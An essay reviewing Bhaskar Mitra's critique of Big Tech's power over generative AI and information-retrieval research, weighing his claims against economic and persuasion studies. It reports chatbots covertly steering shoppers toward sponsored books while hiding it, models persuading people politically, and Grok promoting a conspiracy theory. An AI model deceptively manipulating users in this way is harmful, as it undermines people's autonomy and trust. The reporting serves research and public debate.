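# Bhaskar Mitra's critique of corporate power and dominant research agendas in AI

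## Bhaskar Mitra and the field of information retrieval

Bhaskar Mitra is a computer scientist in Montréal who works on information retrieval (IR), the field of computing that studies and builds search engines, recommender systems and other means of finding information. He worked at Microsoft for almost two decades, mostly on its search engine Bing, and left in 2025. Since 2024 he has argued in papers and blog posts that generative AI (models that produce text, images, code or video) concentrates power in a few technology companies, which he usually calls Big Tech, and that these companies have too much say over what IR researchers work on.

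### What a search system decides

Most people know IR as web search, but the field is wider. Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific information retrieval*, gives the examples of lawyers looking for earlier cases and academics gathering background for a paper. The task is much the same in each case. Someone types a few words, and the system estimates what they want, scores the documents in its collection for relevance to that estimate, and lists them in order of score. A recommender system needs no typed query and works from what the person clicked or watched before.

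Engineers who build information retrieval (IR) systems have a lot of choice in how they rank results. A query of two or three words rarely specifies what someone wants, and relevance has no fixed meaning. Engineers can define it by topic alone, or also consider the source's reputation or the accuracy of its claims. Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, therefore treats IR systems as intermediaries and rejects the view that they are neutral lookup tools. People mostly read from the top of a list, so whoever sets the scoring rules has a large influence on what they read, and on a big platform the same rules apply to everyone's searches.

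A machine-written summary leaves more decisions to the platform, because the reader gets a single text composed from several pages and may never open any of them. Google places such summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam state their finding in the title of *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), which takes the example of someone who overhears talk of "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, and looks it up. In August 2026 Mitra came across a worse case, an Islamophobic Overview that he could reproduce, and he describes it in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*. Replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce the same thing for him, though other people reported harmful answers about other groups. He thinks the results vary with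 place, time and user, and that Google may also be sampling at random from the model's possible answers. If so, a searcher cannot know what anyone else saw.

Neither case is evidence that anyone at Google wanted the output. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) gives possible examples of deliberate steering. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, and China has a technical standard instructing developers to keep generated content in line with "core socialist values". In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa that Musk himself had helped to spread. The evidence of deliberate steering is weaker for Grok because it rests on a suggestive order of events rather than a written rule. For evidence that such steering can affect people, Mitra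 and colleagues rely on 2015 work by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, which found that search results can influence voting preferences.

### From Bing to independent research

Mitra joined Microsoft in 2006 and began working on its search engine, then called Live Search, a year later, according to a profile by IVADO, a Montréal research consortium. Search engines at the time relied heavily on matching words in a query to words on a page. This fails when the two use different words for the same thing, a problem IR researchers call vocabulary mismatch. A neural network can help by representing words as lists of numbers, so that words with related meanings are close together and a query about cars can match a page about automobiles.

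Mitra co-organised the first workshops on neural IR in 2016 and 2017, before deep learning was prominent in the field, and published an introductory book on the subject with his Microsoft colleague Nick Craswell in 2018. His CV of June 2025 also mentions an internal white paper that, by his account, became the basis of Bing's first large-scale effort to move its ranking towards deep learning. His published record is consistent with this. He took a doctorate at University College London during these years, and moved to Microsoft Research in 2022.

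Mitra also helped build tests that other researchers use to compare their systems. MS MARCO, a family of datasets, began with 100,000 real questions from Bing users, each with an answer written by a person, according to Mitra's homepage. It grew to a million questions and added a dataset for ranking passages, with public leaderboards. From 2019 to 2023 he co-organised the Deep Learning Track at TREC, the evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST. The track covered search with very large training sets, which have tens or hundreds of thousands of queries, each with at least one known good result. In 2024 SIGIR, the main professional society for IR, gave him two Early Career Researcher Awards, one for research and one for community engagement. He was elected SIGIR's secretary a year later.

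Mitra built a good part of what he criticises, and his technical work overlapped with his criticism. In 2024, the year of his first long critique, he also co-wrote a paper reporting that large language models (LLMs, the text-producing kind of generative AI) can accurately predict which results searchers prefer. His political conclusions are therefore hard to attribute to ignorance of how search companies work, though his experience does not make them right.

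Mitra now works without an institution. Three of his 2026 papers list him as an independent researcher, including the workshop proposal by Mitra, Mckay and colleagues (2026), *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)*. Drexel University's catalogue record for the proposal lists him at Keio University in Japan, but this is probably wrong, since neither the proposal nor his website mentions Keio.

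### The public interest and the turn to fairness

Mitra often starts from a 1976 conference paper by Nicholas Belkin and Stephen Robertson on the ethical and political implications of theoretical research in information science. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (Mitra, 2026) quotes at length their demand that researchers be willing to limit their inquiry in the public interest. To do so, Belkin and Robertson wrote, "we must have a concept of the public interest" and be able to defend it against contrary demands.

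The most important point for Mitra is that Belkin and Robertson wanted the concept worked out before any conflict arose. A researcher who starts to think about the public interest only when an employer or a government asks for something troubling may not notice that there is a conflict. Mitra complains that fifty years later the field still has no such concept, while search and recommendation have become infrastructure for surveillance and harvesting attention.

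Mitra acknowledges that the field has worked on fairness and related concerns. In 2018, IR researchers at the third Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval (SWIRL) in Lorne, Australia, named fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency as important research directions. Another workshop added safety the following year. A great deal of work followed, mostly on fairness. SWIRL probably recognized a trend that was already under way, since a literature survey Mitra cites in *Search and Society* shows that the rise in publications began after 2016.

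Mitra objects that this work addresses what makes a good system but not what makes a good society. To address the second question, he borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, who define them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can help bring about. One example is Google's stated mission to organise the world's information and make it useful to everyone. Such visions guide what engineers build and what researchers count as progress, usually without anyone having argued for them. Mitra wants researchers in the field to state their imaginaries openly and then choose among them.

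### Equal exposure and the owner of the ranking

An idea Mitra helped develop best shows why he found the fairness work too narrow. In 2020 Fernando Diaz, Mitra and three colleagues published *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. Its principle is that, for a given information need, equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average.

A search engine may score two pages as equally relevant but always return them in the same order. If every reader looks at the first result and half go on to the second, the first page has an exposure of 1 and the second has an exposure of 0.5, only because of how the engine breaks the tie. If the engine instead flipped a coin to choose the order for each search, each page would be first half the time, and both would have an expected exposure of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

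This is an improvement for the page that used to come second. But the calculation takes the relevance scores as given, and the company that owns the engine wrote the rules behind those scores. The company also decides whether to flip the coin and can stop at any time without telling anyone, so the repair leaves its control over the ranking unchanged.

The second problem Mitra raises concerns content. If two articles about the US civil rights movement are both on topic, but one is anti-racist and the other white supremacist, equal relevance would entitle them to equal exposure, which he finds absurd. In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, he anticipates but does not accept, as a general answer, the proposal that the engine score the racist article lower, for instance on accuracy, because this would make the platform's owner the judge of acceptable speech. He wants communities to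 take part in such decisions, but gives no procedure for doing so across millions of different queries.

One of his alternatives seems to run into the same difficulty. When an image search for "CEO" shows too few women and people of colour, he suggests using the results page to teach the history of undervalued labour instead of having an algorithm adjust the pictures. That may well be a better use of the page, but on today's platforms the owner would still have to agree to it.

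Mitra has become more skeptical that fairness research has changed any large search engine. In *Search and Society*, he calls it plausible that companies have used the research without saying so, and also plausible that they have not. Very few fairness studies use search logs, the records of what people typed and clicked, because academics cannot get access to them. Companies' own audits may understate unfairness, because some require users' demographic attributes. In his experience, these are often available only for people who sign in, who tend to be happier with the product than other users. By 2026 he writes that there is little evidence of meaningful use, and that the main result of the work seems to be that researchers feel altruistic and the industry looks ethical. His source for the little evidence is *Search and Society*, where the point was that companies do not disclose what they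 do. That is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it does not support his later, stronger claim.

Mitra calls the fairness work the foundation of the present discussion and thanks the people who did it. But he wants a different starting point, which he calls the critical frame, in contrast to the "liberal" frame of most fairness research. The critical frame's goal is nondomination, a society in which no group holds oppressive power over another. Within this frame, fairness and transparency are means, which researchers should judge by whether they bring that society closer.

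Mitra has since moved closer to Belkin and Robertson. In *Search and Society* he disagreed with them on one point, arguing that the field should make room for many visions, so long as they were humanistic and emancipatory, rather than look for a single universal ideology. The 2026 paper ends with the hope that the critical frame will become the unified approach of the whole field instead of one frame among several. The earlier position left some room for a researcher who cares about fair rankings and also believes in market economies, which Mitra lists among the values of the liberal frame, but it is hard to see how much room the 2026 paper leaves.

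### The main texts

- **2024:** *Search and Society*, a preprint that Mitra wrote while at Microsoft Research. The Information Retrieval Research Journal published it in 2025.
- **2024:** *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, with Henriette Cramer and Olya Gurevich. This preprint surveys risks and possible remedies, and became a chapter in a Springer Nature book.
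- **July 2025:** two blog posts, "Why I am leaving big tech…" on the 16th and "AI as politic of class exploitation" on the 31st.
- **December 2025:** *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, in the same journal, after a preprint in January. It proposes research on methods that "challenge all forms of human oppression".
- **January 2026:** *Information Access of the Oppressed*, the preprint with Nicola Neophytou and Sireesh Gururaja.
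- **June 2026:** *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*.

The July posts are polemics. The other texts are scholarly surveys and position papers, which draw on other people's findings and Mitra's experience and report no experiments of his own on corporate power. Their tone is not always scholarly. The chapter with Cramer and Gurevich is the most conventional, but *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* accuses large corporations of editing their in-house ethics research so that it never examines their own wealth and power. Mitra cites another of his own pieces for this charge.

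## How Mitra says generative AI concentrates power

Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2025) make the argument about power in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, using a scheme from Gausen and colleagues to sort the technology's effects into consequences, mechanisms and risks. A consequence is a large change in society, such as a shift of power. A mechanism is a feature of the technology, or of how companies build it, that helps bring the consequence about. A risk is the resulting harm to particular people. The separation is useful because nobody can repair "concentration of power" directly, but engineers and lawmakers can act on a mechanism.

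The chapter covers five consequences of generative AI: disruption of the information ecosystem, concentration of power, marginalisation, decay of innovation, and ecological damage. The authors list three mechanisms under concentration of power: the compute and data moat, AI persuasion, and AI alignment. They call their treatment "necessarily both incomplete and speculative". The scheme categorises possible harms but does not measure their size.

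### "Can" and "intent"

The chapter makes the modest claim that generative AI can concentrate power "within large companies" because few other institutions have the resources to develop and deploy it. The claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but supporting it would require evidence that a handful of companies hold most of those resources, that outsiders can't get them on reasonable terms, and that the advantage gives the companies influence over other people.

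In July 2025 Mitra went further in "Why I am leaving big tech…", predicting that grand stories about AI will help to produce potentially the biggest accumulation of power and wealth in a few hands in our lifetimes, and adding, "That is the intent". Showing intent requires evidence of what executives were trying to do, such as board papers, strategy documents or testimony. Mitra offers weaker evidence, reporting that companies order every team to put LLMs into its products whether or not they help, and that utopian promises push up share prices. If he is right, executives want higher share prices, but it doesn't follow that they want to control society. Earlier in the post, Mitra also writes that powerful people in the industry either want a "techno-fascist future" or can't imagine anything else, and the second possibility doesn't involve intent. The rest of his argument works without the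 claim about intent.

### The compute and data moat

Companies need vast amounts of text and computing power to train a large model, and more computing power whenever someone uses it. Mitra and colleagues argue that only a handful of institutions, mostly private, own and control these resources while promoting AI as critical social infrastructure.

Some economic analysis points the same way without relying on Mitra's politics. Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote *Market concentration implications of foundation models* for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. *AI monopolies*, a summary of the study in the journal *Economic Policy*, says the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated, a conclusion those donors are unlikely to have wanted.

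The main reason is that training is a fixed cost. A company pays for a training run once, however many customers it later has, so a large company can spread the cost over more sales. The summary cites estimates by the research group Epoch that Google DeepMind spent $650 million to train its Gemini model and that the cost of training the most advanced models was doubling every six months. If that pace held for two years, the cost would double four times, to about $10.4 billion. The figures are old for this field, and the calculation only illustrates how fast this barrier to entry could grow.

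*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which companies with computing power build better models, the models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of machines. Rich companies can also reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance.

Data is a barrier for a different reason: early developers could copy much of the web freely, but publishers have begun to block them. One estimate in the Economic Policy summary is that 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Google, Microsoft and Meta suffer less because they have huge datasets of their own. Mitra also objects when AI companies take writers' work without paying, which is in tension with this concern, because publishers who resist by blocking crawlers or demanding fees also make it harder for new companies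 to compete.

High costs explain how a few companies could come to own most of the machines, but establishing who owns what would require a count that also accounts for renting. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups and overcame the cost barrier largely with money and machines from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Whether that is healthy competition or another form of concentration depends on what the investors can demand in return. Korinek and Vipra worry about such ties. According to Economic Policy, they want antitrust authorities to scrutinize vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, such as chips, models and consumer products. They would also bar monopoly providers from choosing arbitrarily who gets the technology.

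### Open-weight models and public computing

Open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that the moat matters as much as Mitra thinks. Training a model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but once its developer publishes the learned parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so they come from outside the group of American companies that dominates Mitra's examples. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, were among the five that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested as sales assistants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The researchers found no significant difference between any of the five in how well they steered customers.

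Mitra and colleagues accept that making a model downloadable lets other people adapt it and audit it more thoroughly, but they argue that this "does little to challenge the predominant visions" of what AI should be. Someone who downloads an LLM can change its tone, teach it medical vocabulary or remove its refusals. It is still an LLM, and another organisation has already decided what it was trained on and that it should answer a question with a page of fluent text. A researcher who wants to build a different kind of system needs the computing power and data to do so.

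This is a good reply about research, but the objection is about who can use capable models, and downloadable models do weaken the large companies' advantage there. They mostly help developers and rival companies, though, and a person who types a question into Google still gets Google's model. Mitra and his co-authors are also uneasy about open release because nobody can log or moderate what people ask a downloaded model, and further training can undo its safeguards.

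They propose moving computing power and data from private ownership into public infrastructure for independent researchers and developers and those at smaller institutions. Libraries, archives and universities would matter because they hold reliable historical data. They acknowledge that, without careful planning, many small projects may produce nothing new or sustainable. They also note that public computers are subject to the government and local goals of the place where they are located, and that funding existing institutes, new companies or non-profits might sometimes bring faster results. Researchers would also need access to companies' products and usage records, which raises privacy problems.

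Cost is another difficulty. If training costs keep doubling every six months, a public facility would have to grow just as fast to match the largest companies. The proposal makes more sense for people who want to build something smaller and different. The authors seem to intend this, since they hope public control would let people challenge the expectation that models must keep growing.

### Persuasion in the hands of the platform

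The second mechanism begins with the records that search and advertising companies keep of what people do. A company can use these records to build a profile of each user, and a generative model can then write text to suit that profile. A platform funded by advertising has a motive to combine profiles with generated text, and small nudges may add up because people return to the platform so often. Its owner is typically a large company with no democratic control over its decisions. In his slides titled *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (not the paper of the same name), Mitra adds a third element, the ability to align a model with chosen values.

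When Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich wrote, they had little direct evidence on how persuasive the models were, but researchers have since run very large experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Science published in December 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points, and they estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

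Voters' opinions about presidential candidates may be harder to shift than their opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

The Science paper's most important result for Mitra's argument is that personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with personal details, and using a second model that considered those details when choosing the most persuasive reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be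 persuasive, but also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

The personal details were a short written opinion and nine facts such as age and political party. A search company knows far more about someone who has used it for ten years, so stronger personalisation is still possible. But anyone who claims that behavioural data is the key to mass persuasion now needs to provide evidence for it.

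In the same experiments, a small open-weights model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved opinion by about 6 points at first and about 9 after the researchers improved it, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers take this as a sign that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, the improvement came from a second model that picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. That second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations, so the improved system still depended on OpenAI.

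In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so one conversation had little lasting effect. A platform that people consult every day could repeat the message, though these experiments didn't test whether the effects would accumulate.

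Persuading people to act also differs from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition.

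All of these participants were in paid surveys, and the researchers doubt that many people would sit through such conversations otherwise. A search company partly avoids this problem because people already come to it with questions. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is closer to that situation. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if the person noticed nothing.

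| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

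Chance would give 20%, so moving books up the search page had no clear effect. A hidden instruction to the chatbot nearly tripled the figure, and the drop after the researchers added labels was not statistically significant. The stakes were low, since most people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. Still, the result is close to what Mitra fears, and it took only a single session, without years of behavioural data. This suggests that control over the chatbot's instructions matters more than he supposed and that surveillance matters less.

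Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's supplier can decide which positions the model will argue for. That control could matter even if everyone had the same access to AI. They also describe the opposite possibility, that cheap persuasion helps small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

### Who chooses a model's values

The usual method of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Mitra and colleagues agree that this reduces some harmful output, but they object that developers alone now decide which answers are good, a question on which people disagree deeply. They want to keep content moderation but add "civil oversight or broader societal participation". In September 2025 Mitra and Maria Heuss, writing as chairs of a conference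 track, suggested questions for researchers who claim that their alignment work makes users safer, such as who decides what counts as harmful, and whether the method could silence activists or make a platform more attractive to an authoritarian government.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly answer this criticism by publishing long documents on how their models should behave, so outsiders can argue with the stated values. But outsiders get no vote on those values and can't easily check what the companies did in training. Mitra and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on authoritarian capture that secrecy about training makes it inherently difficult to protect models from their owners' ideology.

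In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. This was a form of public participation, and it showed that training a model on public input is technically feasible. But it wasn't oversight, because the company chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Oversight would require that someone outside a company could make it change a model it wanted to keep.

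### Data labour

In the chapter, Mitra and colleagues discuss the appropriation of data labour under marginalisation, but it is also a matter of power because it concerns who gets paid for what the models can do. They borrow a definition of data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The term covers the books, pictures and code that companies take from the web without payment, the low-paid work of labelling data, and the traces people leave by using a product. They describe a possible vicious circle in which a company has professionals correct a model's output, their corrections improve the model, and the improvement weakens their position the next time they negotiate.

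In his post of 31 July 2025, Mitra adds that the tools can lower pay without working well. If managers believe that editing a machine's draft is quick and unskilled, they can offer less for it, even when it takes as long as writing from scratch. He is certain that the owners will keep all the gains, while the chapter is more careful about what may happen. Pay records for the same work before and after a company adopted such tools would help settle the question, but the post includes none.

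### Why a well-meaning company may not be enough

Mitra and colleagues argue that even if a company with this much control used it only for good, the danger would remain, because a government or another powerful actor could take over what the company had built. A platform becomes more worth capturing as more people depend on it and as it becomes better able to influence them. Mitra repeats the argument in the July post and adds that nobody should assume good intentions anyway.

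Mitra and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a case in which the pressure came from a customer, the federal government. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", bars federal agencies from buying models that incorporate ideas such as critical race theory or unconscious bias. A company that wants government contracts then has a reason to change its model, perhaps for everyone if a separate government version costs too much. The order is evidence of attempted capture, but showing that capture occurred would require finding a company that changed its model in response.

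China's content standard, the paper's other state example, points to a weakness in the argument. Concentration makes capture easier because a government has fewer people to pressure, but the standard applies to every Chinese developer, so having more developers would not protect against it. The same worry about state control applies to public computing infrastructure, which would put the machines closer to the state. In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, Mitra (2025) also thinks that decentralised technology is not enough, but his reason is that prejudice survives on small platforms too, and he asks for new forms of governance as well.

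## His case against scale, leaderboards and hype in research

The cost of training large models shuts out academics as well as rival companies. Mitra and colleagues argue that this leads to industry capture, in which companies gain undue influence over what academics study, and that search research may produce fewer new ideas as a result.

### How a company can steer research without giving orders

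Mitra and colleagues describe several pressures on researchers, none of which requires a company to forbid anything. Suppose a doctoral student wants to study large models, but her university can't afford to train one. She needs computing power or data from a company, which is more likely to share them for a project it can use. She could download an open-weight model, but then she will mostly be finding new uses for a design someone else chose. If she hopes to work in industry later, she has another reason to pick a topic companies care about. Her colleague, who wants to build a completely different kind of search system, may find that generative AI has taken most of the research money.

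Critics face these pressures too, because they need a company's cooperation to examine its systems. Researchers who care about social effects are so busy listing the harms of each new technology and looking for fixes that they have little time to build something better. If generative AI disappoints, people may use the money already spent to justify spending more.

Companies also influence research more directly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius, Mitra and colleagues point out that companies pay academics who continue to publish under their university's name, sponsor doctorates, and fund conferences, including those on the harms of algorithms.

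These arguments are plausible, but they describe incentives, and neither paper measures how many projects those incentives changed. Researchers could compare the topics students proposed with the ones they eventually worked on, or follow a research group after a company withdrew its support.

Mitra takes much of the argument from Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) compares the tech industry's influence over AI research with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, when dissenters risked punishment. It also argues that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. This goes too far, because the Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, was a new technique, and Mitra himself counts it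 among the key ingredients that search researchers borrowed from neighbouring fields. But it came from Google, and much of its appeal was that it made good use of more hardware, so it also partly supports her claim.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that the race for scale leaves some topics neglected, such as applications in health, education and the climate.

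### Counting values, authors and money

Mitra's main evidence about researchers' priorities is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), which examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and marked every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Of the 100 papers, 68% did not mention any societal need, only 4% made a rigorous case that the work met one, and 98% did not mention possible harms.

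In the same study, the share of papers with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19. When Birhane and colleagues also counted funding, 79% of the later papers had corporate ties, almost as many as had university ties (81%). They also report that Big Tech's share rose from 21% to 66%, but they describe this in one place as a share of papers and in another as a share of the companies involved, so the other figures are safer to cite.

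Mitra cites the study for its conclusion that the dominant values support the concentration of power. That conclusion depends on interpreting the text, not on the counts alone. The percentages for values also combine all four years, so they can't show whether priorities changed as companies arrived. Researchers may have prized accuracy just as much in 2008. The most cited papers also tend to present general methods, which give researchers less reason to discuss a particular social need than a medical system would, for example.

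In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) looked for company names in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding grew from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This doesn't show that industry funding leads to more citations, because companies may be good at picking strong teams.

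These shares are much smaller than one would expect from talk of capture. Public and non-profit funders supported 51% of the papers, about five times as many as industry did. But the method gives only a lower limit on industry funding, because a Google employee need not acknowledge a Google salary as funding. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier findings closer to what Mitra fears. In one study, a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. In another, 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to Big Tech.

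Mitra's field seems to receive less industry funding than neighbouring fields. The two conferences on search and the web accounted for about 5% of the papers in the sample but only 3% of the industry-funded ones. But a company can influence a field without funding its papers, and Mitra helped one company do this.

### MS MARCO and the pull of a leaderboard

Academics had rarely had access to as much real search data as Microsoft released in MS MARCO, so they adopted it widely. Its leaderboards also made it easy for them to compare systems.

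The passage leaderboard shows how a score can fail to measure what it is supposed to. A system gets 1 point for a question if it puts the passage marked as correct first, ½ if it puts it second and ⅓ if it puts it third, and its score is the average over all questions. For most questions, assessors marked only one passage out of millions. If a system puts a better, unmarked passage first and the marked one second, it gets ½ point, while a system that misses the better passage and puts the marked one first gets 1 point.

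Mitra worries that when researchers mainly want to win, "scientific inquiry takes a back seat" and the people with the most computing power and data set the direction of research. A rich laboratory can climb a leaderboard by training a larger model or trying more settings, without learning why the new version works, while a small university group with a more interesting idea may rank far lower. He prefers the tradition of TREC, an evaluation series in which he ran a track. Its organisers call this tradition "coopetition", meaning that participants compare systems in order to understand the task together. He quotes the information retrieval researcher Ian Soboroff, who said the datasets used in such evaluations "were not built to be solved".

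The MS MARCO ranking task began as a competition, and its organisers later remodelled it on TREC. In a passage Mitra quotes, they compare the maker of a benchmark to "the Pied Piper guiding a significant section of the community" towards particular lines of research. This is useful evidence because they are admitting their own influence. They advise other benchmark makers to discuss their choices openly with the field.

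Mitra cites an estimate that almost four in five papers at the 2020 SIGIR conference involved deep learning. That doesn't show how much corporate influence harmed research, because researchers also had a good reason to use deep learning, which is that it worked. MS MARCO also gave universities data that they could not have collected themselves. If Microsoft had kept it private, the data barrier that Mitra complains about would have been higher.

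By 2026 his objection extends beyond competition to the datasets themselves. A standard dataset fixes the documents, the questions and the judgments about which documents are relevant. Mitra objects that documents and questions don't exist independently of the search engine, because publishers write pages to rank well and people learn what to ask from what they find. No fixed dataset can capture this, so a fairer leaderboard wouldn't satisfy him. He wants researchers to model the whole process, including who has power in it. But he offers no measure for comparing two systems, which makes it hard to know whether a new method is any better.

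Mathematicians have made a similar complaint. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objects to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Their case is weaker than Mitra's in one respect, because a proof stays true and people can study it for decades, while a top score on MS MARCO is worth little once someone beats it. But in both fields, whoever can afford the largest effort has a lot of influence over which problems get attention.

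### Hype as the product

In his July 2025 posts, Mitra argues that hype is part of what AI companies sell, because it raises share prices and lets employers pay less. He calls the "AI productivity myth" the key source of profit, ahead of the tools.

In a hypothetical example, a magazine pays a freelance writer $500 for an article that takes 10 hours, or $50 an hour. The editor reads that AI halves writing time and offers $250. But the writer has to check and rewrite the AI's draft, so the article takes 9 hours and hourly pay falls to about $28. To keep the old rate, the magazine would have to pay $450.

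In general, the new hourly rate is the old one multiplied by (1 − assumed saving) ÷ (1 − real saving). Here that is $50 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9. If AI really halved the time, the writer would still earn $50 an hour, but the magazine would keep the whole $250 saving and the writer would need twice as many commissions to earn the same income. So a worker can earn less per hour because the promise is false, or gain nothing per hour even though it is true. Mitra expects both outcomes and doesn't always separate them.

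The pay cut happens only if the magazine can set a price per article, the writer has no better offer and no union to refuse the new rate, and enough other writers accept $250 for work the magazine considers just as good. Mitra thinks generative AI helps to create this last condition, because someone who edits machine drafts is easier to replace than a writer with a distinctive style. The editor's mistake must also last. The price should recover if good writers leave, or if a rival magazine finds out how long the work takes and offers $350.

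The best large test so far gives little support to the claim about pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average. The economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. If hype alone could cut wages quickly, the cuts should have appeared in these records, because publicity was enormous during this period and the actual time savings were small.

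Mitra's mechanism is less likely to work in Denmark, however, because unions are strong and many workers have collective agreements. The records also mostly cover employees, while his argument fits freelancers best. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. That agrees with his view of who keeps the surplus, although the surplus was very small. I therefore think the pay argument reasonably describes what can happen to workers in a weak position, but not the whole labour market.

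### What the results of 2026 change

Birhane, Mitra and their co-authors define hyping a technology as "promoting AI capabilities without empirical evidence or conceptual rigour". By that definition, a promise stops being hype once there is evidence for it, and much of that evidence appeared in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came in November.

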